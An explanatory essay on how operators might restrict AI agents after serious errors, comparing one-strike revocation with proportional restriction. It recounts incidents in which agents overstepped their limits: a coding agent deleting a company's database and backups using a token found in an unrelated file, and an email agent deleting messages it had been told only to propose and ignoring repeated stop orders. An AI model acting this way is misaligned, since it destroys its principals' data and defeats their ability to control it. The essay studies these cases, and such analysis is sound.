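# Permanent or proportional restriction of AI agents after a serious error

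## The decision after an AI agent's serious error

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or moving money, as well as producing text. Companies, governments and hospitals give agents work that staff would otherwise do, and some agents run unsupervised for hours. Sometimes an agent makes an error that causes irreversible harm, or nearly does. Its operators must then decide how much of its independence to take away and whether to restore any of it.

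Responses range from a one-strike rule to proportional restriction. Under a one-strike rule, a single error of a specified kind permanently ends the agent's autonomy. Under proportional restriction, the operator matches the severity, scope and duration of the restriction to the error and the remaining risk. How much these policies differ in practice depends on how agents first gain power.

### Agents, permissions and autonomy

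Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The model cannot act on its own, so developers connect it to tools that let it write to a database, control a device or make a payment. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, lists the other usual parts: written instructions, memory, planning, and controls that limit what the agent can do.

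Permissions are the most important of those controls. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "permission" for a rule allowing one specific operation, and "authority" for all the resources an agent may reach and effects it may produce. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation. Two agents built on the same model can hold different permissions. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires.

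Agents with the same permissions can differ in how often they stop to ask. IMDA therefore separates an agent's action-space (what it can do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to do it). Both matter after a serious error, so a useful definition of autonomy here is the set of actions an agent may take without a person approving each one. An operator can shrink that set by removing a permission or by requiring approval each time the agent uses it.

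*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents by what is left for the user to do:

1. As an operator, the user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over at any point.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent leads.
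4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent hits a blocker or reaches a consequential action that needs a signature.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

The essay's central claim is that developers choose an agent's level, and can do so independently of its capability, so a very capable agent can operate at level one. This lets an operator restrict an agent after an error by moving it down the scale without changing the model. A weakness of level five is that the organisation running the agent can only switch it off when something goes wrong, and must build any milder response afterwards.

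### An agent that deletes patient records

Suppose a hospital group runs an agent that installs security updates on its servers, restarts crashed services, checks backups and clears disk space. While clearing space, the agent deletes a storage volume that holds patient records. The backup job had been skipping that volume for months and nobody had noticed, so the scans, allergy notes and case histories are gone.

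The next morning nobody knows why it happened. The model may have misjudged what the volume was for. A technician may have labelled it as temporary storage, or an outsider may have planted text in a file to redirect the agent.

The hospital group considers two responses. Policy A permanently revokes all of the agent's autonomy. Policy B removes its power to delete, lets it continue its other work, and reviews the matter once investigators have found the cause.

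The case is invented but plausible. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials in which 28% of organisations already had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey was for Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the results, but the article also describes the danger that agents with broad access to health records could remove information or change doctors' orders.

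An accident similar to the hospital's seems to have happened in Swedish television. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of a competition show, and that the backup system failed. The editors had to start again from the raw footage. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" rather than to AI. The hospital can expect the same dispute over whether people or the AI caused the error.

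### Restriction, shutdown and retraining

Policies A and B both restrict the agent, so it keeps working but with fewer powers. Even under Policy A, it could draft a repair plan or suggest a command, as long as a technician reads the suggestion and decides whether to run it.

Shutdown stops all of an agent's work, including the useful part. It makes most sense in the first minutes after an error, when the damage may still be spreading. IMDA advises organisations to match the intervention to the severity of the alert. Under its guidance, a minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a more serious one may require halting the agent until a person has reviewed it, and a catastrophic malfunction may call for termination and a fallback system.

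To retrain a model, the developer adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, which produces a new version of the model. A hospital that rents its model from a developer cannot do this on its own. Retraining also does not change the agent's permissions, so a retrained agent that still has permission to delete data can do so again.

Shutdown, restriction and retraining can follow one another. The hospital might shut the agent down overnight, restrict it in the morning and press the developer for a better model over the following months. After a shutdown or retraining, the hospital still has to decide what the agent may do once it is running again.

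### The four features of a restriction

Any restriction has a trigger, a scope, a duration and a condition for restoration.

The trigger is the kind of error that leads to the restriction. It can be as narrow as the permanent loss of a patient's record, or much wider. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies, recommends protocols that automatically cut an agent's permissions when unexpected behaviour emerges. A trigger that wide will catch plenty of harmless behaviour. The hospital must also decide whether near misses count. If the agent issues the delete command and a technician happens to cancel it in time, the patients lose nothing, but the agent has made the same error as if the deletion had gone through.

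A restriction's scope is which agent and which tasks it covers. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos set these limits before any accident, but a hospital could set similar ones after one. Specifying which agent to restrict is tricky because one model version may run as many copies at once.

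A restriction can last for a fixed term, indefinitely, or permanently. An indefinite restriction has no end date, but somebody keeps the authority to reopen the case, whereas a permanent one closes the case for good. Another option is to make the agent's powers expire instead of the restriction. Sean Kelly, a physician and executive at Imprivata, suggests in Bettelheim's article that health systems issue credentials that let an agent do a task only for a specified time. The agent's autonomy then lapses unless somebody renews it.

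The condition for restoration sets out what must happen before the agent regains a power, and who decides. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a paper on automating repeat tasks, proposes that reducing an agent's autonomy should need no authorisation, that every promotion should need a person's, and that the agent should never set its own level. A mistaken reduction loses some useful work, while a mistaken promotion can lead to the loss of the records. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that access rights be revoked automatically when the agent stops meeting measures of trust. A hospital could also ask for an outside judgement, such as the certificates proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. These would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew them whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed.

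Someone must also have the authority to impose the restriction. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the governance of a generic AI developer from published safety frameworks and regulation. They found a named decision-maker with authority to expand a deployment, but none with authority to reduce it. Such a person may well exist inside a company without appearing in the public record. If a hospital has named nobody, its staff will be arguing about who can act while the agent is still running.

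### The two policies and the settings between them

Policies A and B are two of the ways to set these features. In the table, the trigger is always the permanent loss of patient records.

| Setting | Scope | Duration | Condition for restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-strike rule (Policy A) | All tasks | Permanent | None |
| Indefinite restriction with review | All tasks | No end date | The hospital's board accepts new evidence |
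| Fixed-term restriction | All tasks | Six months | The term runs out |
| Standing approval rule | Deletion only | Permanent | None, but the agent may delete when a person approves |
| Proportional restriction (Policy B) | Deletion only | Until a review after investigators find the cause | Reviewers accept the explanation and the fix |

The standing approval rule is permanent yet much milder than Policy A, so a permanent restriction need not be severe. A proportional policy can also be severe. It could remove all of an agent's autonomy and not restore it if investigators concluded that the agent would probably repeat the error and that no control could stop it. The one-strike rule differs because it fixes the outcome in advance, regardless of what caused the triggering error.

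Policy A is permanent only as long as the hospital's directors keep their commitment not to reconsider it. Nothing physical stops them from changing their minds next year.

### Who holds these positions

Most published guidance favours graduated control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise organisations to increase an agent's independence in stages, roll back autonomy and access in response to failures, and design agents that keep partly working when some functions fail. IMDA's advice on alerts is also graduated.

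This is weaker evidence against the one-strike rule than it looks, because neither document considers and rejects the rule. Both are mostly about deploying agents carefully, and only a small part of each covers what to do after a failure.

They also restrict agents more before any error than the word "graduated" suggests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and require human approval before they delete critical records. IMDA lists permanently deleting data among the irreversible actions that should need approval. A hospital that had followed either document would have had most of Policy B in place before the accident. Policy B therefore partly corrects the original set-up, which counts in its favour if the set-up caused the accident but is a concern if the agent itself was the problem.

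The one-strike position appears mostly in arguments about catastrophic risk, and even there it is usually implied. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) addresses the risk of human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe. Osogami argues that single actions are harmless under normal conditions because developers can identify and exclude the harmful ones, but that nobody can be confident about a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions. The simplest form of his proposal lets an agent take T consecutive steps on its own only if every sequence of T − 1 steps is already known to carry very low risk. He also cites Cohen and colleagues' view that developers should never build certain agents capable of long-term planning.

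Neither position is a one-strike rule, because a ban on development comes before any error and lengthening the permitted sequence one step at a time is a graduated method. But this literature supplies the premise a one-strike rule needs, that some losses are too large for anyone to learn about by trial and error (the ruin argument). Losing patient records is terrible for the patients but far less serious than extinction, so anyone who uses the ruin argument to defend Policy A has to explain why it applies to a loss of that size.

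### What each side has to show

A simple comparison makes the burdens clearer. Take one of the agent's tasks and one month. Let *b* be the forgone benefit, the value lost because a restricted agent does not do work it would have done well. Let *p* be the extra chance of an irreversible error when the agent does the task alone instead of the staff who would replace it, and let *L* be the loss if that error happens. On expected value alone, restricting the task is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *b*. If unsupervised security updates are worth $20,000 a month to the hospital and the loss would be $50 million, the break-even value of *p* is 0.0004, or one in 2,500 a month. (These figures are purely illustrative.)

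Policy A restricts every task in every future month. Its defenders can try to show that *pL* exceeds *b* in every case. If they can't, they can argue that nobody can distinguish safe tasks from dangerous ones well enough to do better, or that the rule has other benefits, such as making hospitals more careful before they give agents permission to delete. Policy A also rules out any later review, so its defenders must explain to the hospital why the restriction should remain even if it turns out that a technician mislabelled the volume.

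Defenders of Policy B must first show that it contains the risk. An agent without the delete command may still lose records if it can overwrite files, reformat a disk or change the backup schedule. Until investigators find the cause of the error, the agent also continues its other work with what may be an unidentified fault, and the hospital needs grounds for thinking this tolerable. Managers who have gone months without some of the agent's help will want it back, so a real review also requires reviewers who can refuse them.

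Both sides rely on somebody recognising an irreversible loss when it happens, which is difficult. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into classes of reversibility, warns that the existence of an undo command is not enough to justify autonomy. People can also mistake a recoverable loss for a permanent one. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, with a single call to its cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and the founder was soon writing about lost reservations and legal counsel. Two days later the company recovered its data, as Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports. A one-strike rule for irreversible losses, applied on the first day, would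 have permanently ended that agent's autonomy over a loss that turned out to be recoverable.

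## What makes a harm irreversible

Before the hospital group can apply Policy A, somebody has to decide whether losing the records was an irreversible harm. Nurses can replace the allergy records by asking patients again, but nobody can repeat a scan of a tumour that surgeons removed three years ago. Most of the case histories fall in between, since doctors could rebuild parts of them from letters and prescriptions, slowly and with mistakes.

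### Lost choices and irreplaceable things

In one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. If the hospital used the word this way, almost any loss would trigger Policy A, even a deleted temporary file.

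In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two narrower ideas in mind. One is a loss of flexibility, where an action closes off choices that people may want later, when they know more. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its option value. The other is the loss of something irreplaceable, such as a species. His examples are mostly environmental, but he extends both ideas to public health and medicine.

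The hospital's deletion could do harm in both ways. Without last year's scan, a radiologist can't tell whether a shadow on this year's is new, so the patient may no longer be able to wait safely. If the volume also held a video that a dying patient had recorded for her children, losing it wouldn't limit anyone's medical choices, but no payment or substitute would replace it.

Sunstein's reasoning implies that the agent's benefits could justify some risk to the video even if nothing can replace it. People regularly trade irreplaceable things against ordinary ones, and even parents take only some of the precautions that would protect their children. Calling a loss unique describes what kind of loss it is, but the hospital must still decide how much to give up to prevent it.

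Sunstein also doubts that a clear line separates reversible harms from irreversible ones, since the question is often how much it would cost to go back. The hospital could define a harm as irreversible when the people affected cannot regain the earlier state, or an equivalent they would accept, by the time they need it and at a cost they can bear. It would still have to specify who does the restoring, by what deadline and at what cost, and a one-strike rule requires it to do so in advance.

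### Irreversible is not the same as catastrophic

Some irreversible losses are too minor to justify special precautions. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth. The hospital's equivalent might be losing the only copy of a 2019 canteen menu.

A catastrophe can also be reversible. Suppose a payments agent sends the hospital group's entire cash reserve to the wrong supplier. The group misses its payroll and nearly collapses, until a court orders the supplier to return the money with interest and the group pays its staff in full, with compensation. This is a financial disaster that the group can reverse almost completely. (Almost, because some employee will have missed a rent payment and lost a flat.)

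Irreversibility makes a serious harm worse, but a trivial harm is still trivial if it can't be undone. A one-strike rule for "irreversible loss" therefore also needs a minimum size of loss. Otherwise, an agent that permanently deleted a canteen menu would lose its autonomy for good.

### Five classes of action

The definition so far applies to harms, which people can assess only after they happen. Operators also need to know, before an agent acts, whether they could undo the result. *Can You Undo It?*, published in November 2026, sorts actions into five classes for this purpose. The hospital examples below are invented.

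| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested autonomy | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | Reading how full a disk is |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private settings file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Renting a server that the hospital can cancel for a small fee |
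| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Removing a doctor's access to records |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act alone | Emailing a patient's scan to a stranger |

R1 requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that whoever the agent acts for can restore that state without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

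A program assigns the class by fixed rules, without a language model. It starts with the broadest effect the tool can have, then checks the particular call. It lowers the class only if the call matches a narrow form that the rules list as safer, such as previewing a change to a file without making it. An unknown tool gets R4 unless its maker has supplied a trusted label. An operator can lower some classes by confirming that a copy exists before the action runs, but can never lower the class of a disclosure, because a backup doesn't stop people from knowing what they have already read.

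The program also takes earlier steps into account. Once an agent has read data, the program treats any later action that could send data outside as R4, unless the operator has approved the destination. In a replay of 2,158 recorded agent runs, it flagged the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where one could be identified, compared with 18 for a simple rule requiring confirmation before any change. All 11 extra catches depended on treating fetching a web page as a possible leak, so the advantage is fragile.

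The researchers also classified 536 real tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They put 333 in R0. Of the other 203, which change something, they put 115 (57%) in R4 and only 31 in R1.

These labels are drafts that the two researchers prepared with AI help. One of them later rated 148 of the tools again, working from AI suggestions, and matched the draft on only 75. Another 67 moved to a more severe class, including 30 of the 31 tools in R1. Part of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who would carry out the repair. So even people who had just defined "restorable" found it hard to apply.

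### Reversing a command and reversing its consequences

Small experiments in the same paper show that an undo can work as designed and still fail. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. A method that compared and merged the versions kept the colleague's change. When both edits touched the same line, this method stopped and left the decision to a person.

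A database test had the same problem. The agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and undoing the agent's command deleted the row along with the table. The database then looked as it had at the start, so a check against the original would have shown a perfect recovery.

Other undo commands restored too little. Reversing a commit (a saved set of changes) in Git, a version-control program, brought back the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge. After a browser tab closed, Chromium and Firefox could restore unsaved text from a plain form, but Safari could not. All three lost drafts in a richer text editor. The researchers chose these cases to find weaknesses, so the results don't show how often undo fails in ordinary use.

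Even a perfect undo affects only the system where the command ran. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a rollback can restore a code repository while a message the agent sent remains public. The harm could be much worse in the hospital case. A doctor could give penicillin to an allergic patient whose note was missing, and the patient could die before technicians recovered the deleted notes.

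Developers publish little about recovery. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents, and found that 40 clearly explained how agents use tools but only two clearly explained recovery. Companies may have unpublished recovery procedures.

### Was the PocketOS data lost?

The PocketOS deletion, which at first looked permanent, is a good test of these definitions.

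Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database and, according to Crane, the backups too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours later, Railway, the company hosting the data, still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.

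That Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Early press coverage treated the loss as final. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that the accident had wiped out months of data.

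Railway then published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company recovered the database and that the customer was running again with all its data. Railway keeps separate offsite backups in case of disasters, and the deletion had only made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post on 27 April, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

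The later account is right that the data was recovered, since Crane, the founder who had announced the loss, also announced the recovery. It is less certain that every record came back. Railway described the recovered data as "all their data", but it had a reputation to repair, and Crane wrote only that Railway had recovered the data. Crane's mistake about the backups was understandable, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deleted them.

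The correction didn't reach every record of the incident. The summary in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". A hospital checking an agent's history there could count a permanent loss that never happened.

Whether the harm was reversible depends on who is asking and when. A rental business with a customer at the counter on Saturday couldn't get the records when it needed them. PocketOS couldn't restore them, but Railway could. On the five-class scale, the deletion looked like R4 on Friday and R3 by Monday, when the records proved recoverable, but only by another company's staff.

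Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay on dashboard deletions to deletions sent by a program, which used to take effect at once. Customers can cancel either kind during the delay. The same command from the same agent would now be close to R1 for those two days.

### Over 200 emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer in her home. She told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

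The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, then ordered it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It carried on, so she ran to the computer and shut it down there. According to Yue, the inbox was too large, and her instruction disappeared when the agent compressed its earlier conversation to make room. She says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

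The harm may well have been reversible. The commands in the screenshot refer to moving old mail to the trash, and Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages* says that users can recover messages from the trash for 30 days. If Yue's account worked this way and the agent did nothing more, she could have restored the emails herself. The action would then be R1 for 30 days and R4 after that. Nobody seems to have reported whether she got the emails back.

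Public records of the incident differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the deletion of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete them. If restriction is triggered by the harm done, whether the agent keeps its autonomy might depend on which entry its operator read.

### Harm done, harm risked or type of action

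The trigger for a restriction could be the harm an error caused, the harm it risked, or the type of action the agent took. The third trigger covers any mistaken action in class R3 or R4. The table applies each trigger to the two real cases and two versions of the hospital case.

| Event | Harm done | Harm risked | Type of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's agent deletes records that have no backup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
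| A technician cancels the same command in time | No | Yes | Yes |
| PocketOS | Yes on Saturday, probably no by Monday | Yes | Yes |
| OpenClaw moves emails to the trash | No | Arguable | No |

Actual harm is the most natural trigger, because there are victims and an operator doesn't have to speculate about what might have happened. But this trigger depends heavily on luck. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same delete command and asked for help. In the support thread, Railway's *Postgres volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. By that answer, the customer's loss was irreversible, though it may have recovered the data later. PocketOS's loss turned out to be reversible, as Railway found the data after Crane's post had spread widely. The publicity may have helped, but it had nothing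 to do with how well the agent behaved.

Counting only realised harm can lead to restricting the wrong agents. Suppose, for illustration, that one mistaken deletion in ten hits data that has no working backup. An agent that makes five such deletions has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of causing no permanent loss, while an agent that makes only one has a 10% chance of causing permanent loss. The worse agent will therefore usually keep its autonomy, and one in ten of the better agents will lose theirs.

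Incident records also tend to omit near misses. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 incidents from two public databases and excluded 52 candidates in which the agent had caused no failure or harm. That was reasonable for a study of failures, but an operator who used such records to estimate how often agents make dangerous mistakes would mostly be counting the mistakes that happened to end badly. Wang and colleagues also found that what people can stop or undo depends heavily on how an organisation has set up the agent, another reason not to judge the model by the damage alone.

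An agent can make a bad decision and still produce a good result. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent that resumes work from a draft that has already failed a required check, then happens to repair it. The final document is fine, so anyone who looks only at it will miss the error. Zhang and Liu recommend assessing the decision separately from the result.

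Sunstein discusses a legal precedent for counting risk. A US law requires officials to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. In 1989 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that when officials skip the study, the harm the law aims to prevent has already occurred, because an uninformed decision raises the risk to the environment. By that reasoning, a cancelled deletion counts as much as a completed one. But somebody has to estimate the risk afterwards, and a manager who wants the agent back will be inclined to underestimate it.

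Using the type of action avoids most of that argument, because the operator can classify actions before anything goes wrong. But the labels are still unreliable, and this approach misses the OpenClaw case, where the worrying part was that the agent kept going after its owner told it to stop. The best triggers are probably a mistaken R3 or R4 action, judged by what the operator knew at the time, and, separately, ignoring an order to stop.

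This is a problem especially for Policy A, because a trigger broad enough to remove most of the luck would permanently end an agent's autonomy over a command that a technician cancelled and that hurt nobody. Under Policy B, the hospital would review the same event and delete files by hand for some weeks.

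## The case for permanent revocation after one error

Hardly anyone has defended Policy A in full, so the argument below is a reconstruction, drawn mostly from probability theory and the long dispute over precaution in environmental law.

1. Some losses are so large that no later gain makes up for them.
2. Repeating a task often enough turns even a small risk of such a loss into a near certainty.
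3. A serious error shows that this agent's risk is not negligible.
4. No safe test could show that the risk has gone.
5. The benefit the hospital gives up is limited, and it can get most of it by other means.

Therefore, the hospital should revoke the agent's autonomy permanently.

Premises 1, 2 and 5 are about the stakes, and would apply to any agent (or person) doing the same work. Premise 3 is about this agent in particular. Premise 4 is the reason for making the revocation permanent, because a hospital that could safely test for the fault would have a reason to reconsider later. Premise 4 has some support in AI safety research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe, but the outline works only where an unacceptable outcome would take many bad actions, and in this case a single action deleted the patient records.

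### Ruin and ordinary loss

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give the best-known defence of premise 1 in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They call a loss "ruin" when recovery is impossible. A gambler who has lost everything can't play the next hand, however good the odds, and an extinct species doesn't come back. They measure harm by how long the destruction lasts as well as by its size, so they count total, permanent destruction as infinite harm. Any chance above zero of infinite harm then outweighs every finite benefit, so there is no point in weighing costs against benefits.

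Losing patient records is not ruin in the sense Taleb and colleagues use, so their argument does not settle the matter. They reserve it for harm that can spread through a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity, and leave local harm to ordinary risk management. They include nuclear power, in small amounts, among the ordinary risks. A meltdown would be terrible, but researchers have studied the danger closely and the damage would stay local, so governments can weigh the risks against the benefits. The damage from a deleted storage volume is much more local than that from a meltdown. Taleb and colleagues also warn against mistaking local harm for ruin, and compare the overreaction to dangerous surgery for a benign growth.

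A defender of Policy A could try to show that agents' errors do spread. Taleb and colleagues use the nineteenth-century potato famine to show how planting a single crop over large areas increases the risk of ruin. They contrast this with crossing the road, where one pedestrian's fatal mistake doesn't make others repeat it and may teach them to look. Copies of one model version are more like the potatoes. If the model itself misjudged the volume, every hospital that uses it is exposed to the same fault, and many could lose records in the same month. That is a good reason to worry about a widely used model, but revoking the autonomy of one hospital's agent would do little to reduce the risk at the others.

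Someone also has to show how the harm would spread, and they can't do that with arithmetic. The Parrott Lab, a crop research group at the University of Georgia, objects that Taleb and colleagues ignore biological constraints when they treat genetically modified crops as a ruin risk. Taleb and colleagues reject this sort of objection in advance, saying nobody asks a carpenter about the odds at roulette. The lab's point is more convincing in the hospital's case, because whether one deletion can spread depends on how the servers and backups connect, and the technicians know that better than a probability theorist.

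Infinite losses also make it impossible to compare options by expected loss. If the agent and a technician could both cause ruin, both have an infinite expected loss, even if the technician is a thousand times safer. The hospital would instead have to choose whoever was less likely to cause the disaster, which is sensible but might favour the agent.

Premise 1 also has a more modest version. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calls some AI errors irreparable because a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly later. That's true, but every country allows driving because the benefits of all the other journeys seem to outweigh the harm from crashes, even though they don't repair it. So in the hospital case, premise 1 amounts to the claim that the loss is very large, and the argument depends on how large it is.

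### A small risk repeated a million times

Premise 2 follows from arithmetic. If each task independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of completing *n* tasks without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a risk of one in a million per task, this comes to about 63% over a million tasks.

| Number of tasks | Risk of 1 in 10 million per task | Risk of 5 in 10 million per task | Risk of 1 in a million per task |
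|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1 million | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 3 million | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 10 million | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Taleb and colleagues argue that people get into trouble by treating each exposure to a risk as a one-off. If the risk was reasonable yesterday, it looks just as reasonable today, and someone who reasons this way every day eventually goes bust.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to language models, but gives each request its own probability of failure. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests and then release it to answer billions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use. When the researchers sampled many answers to the same request, the model occasionally gave useful instructions for making dangerous substances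 in response to some requests it usually refused. They also note that a few of the worst requests often account for much of the risk.

If the hospital's risk is uneven in the same way, the 63% is misleading. Suppose 1,000 of the agent's million tasks each have a one in 1,000 chance of destroying records, and the rest have none. The average risk per task is still one in a million, and the total risk is still 63%. But the hospital could eliminate the agent's risk by giving those 1,000 tasks to a technician, and the agent would keep 99.9% of its work. This works only if the hospital can identify those tasks, which defenders of Policy A doubt.

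A catastrophe can also take a long time to become nearly certain. An agent that does 200 tasks a day needs almost 14 years to complete a million, and its chance of a catastrophe in the first year is about 7%. If the hospital then halved the risk every year, with better backups or a better model, the chance of ever having a catastrophe would be about 14%, however long the agent worked. So a catastrophe is only inevitable if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. But the hospital might not be able to tell whether it had halved the risk, which is premise 4 again.

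### The break-even rule

Each extra task adds benefit as well as risk, so Premise 2 alone is not a reason to stop. As in the earlier monthly comparison, autonomy is worth keeping on expected value only if the benefit per task is greater than *p* times the loss, where *p* is the agent's own risk before subtracting the risk from whoever would do the work instead. Suppose autonomy is worth $50 a task and a catastrophe would cost $100 million. Then *p* must be below 50 divided by 100 million, or 5 in 10 million. An agent with a risk of one in a million fails this test, because each task brings in $50 but has an expected loss of $100.

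The rule doesn't depend on the number of tasks. At a risk of one in 10 million per task, an agent that does 10 million tasks will probably cause a catastrophe. It will also produce $500 million of benefit, against an expected loss of $100 million. If the hospital can survive the loss, premise 2 doesn't strengthen the case for revocation.

It matters a lot whether the hospital can absorb the loss. A hospital group with $60 million in reserves can't set a $100 million loss against later gains, because it would be bankrupt before they arrived. It is in the gambler's position, so it should either insist on a much lower risk than the rule allows or buy insurance. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning models with a written specification, similarly recommends that an AI model accept a worse expected outcome in return for less variance where the consequences may be irreversible, though how much worse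 is a matter of judgement.

The rule also requires a more precise estimate of *p* than anyone is likely to have. Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their misuse forecasts. That is impressive, but a tenfold error could make an agent with a one-in-a-million risk, which fails the test, look like one with a one-in-10-million risk, which passes easily.

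### Risks on all sides

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein defends a form of precaution that doesn't depend on infinite losses. He argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. A manager who hears "one in a million" may treat the risk as zero, even though the expected loss in the example above is $100 a task. Sunstein also thinks politicians delay when precautions cost money now and bring benefits much later, and hospital directors could do the same.

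His remaining reason is that sometimes nobody can put a probability on the outcome. The hospital is in roughly this position on the morning after the deletion. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) describes one response to such uncertainty, the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. The rule may give the hospital no reason to prefer either policy, because a technician can also delete a volume of patient records, so the worst case may be just as bad after revocation under Policy A.

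*The Paralyzing Principle* mainly attacks a stronger form of precaution, which would require regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein objects that there are risks on all sides. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. Strict limits on arsenic in public water could push people towards private wells that contain more of it. He argues that the strong principle, taken literally, forbids every option, including doing nothing. He gives a similar warning about his own principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), noting that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

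The hospital has the same problem, because somebody has to take over the agent's work. Let *q* be the chance that the replacement causes the catastrophe on a given task. The agent should keep its autonomy if the benefit per task is greater than (*p* − *q*) times the loss. Suppose the agent's risk is one in a million and the technicians' is three in a million. Revocation would raise the chance of a catastrophe over a million tasks from 63% to 95%, and the hospital would also lose the $50 benefit per task. If the technicians' risk is only one in 10 million, revocation lowers the chance to about 10% and avoids an expected loss of $90 a task, which is well above the $50 benefit given up.

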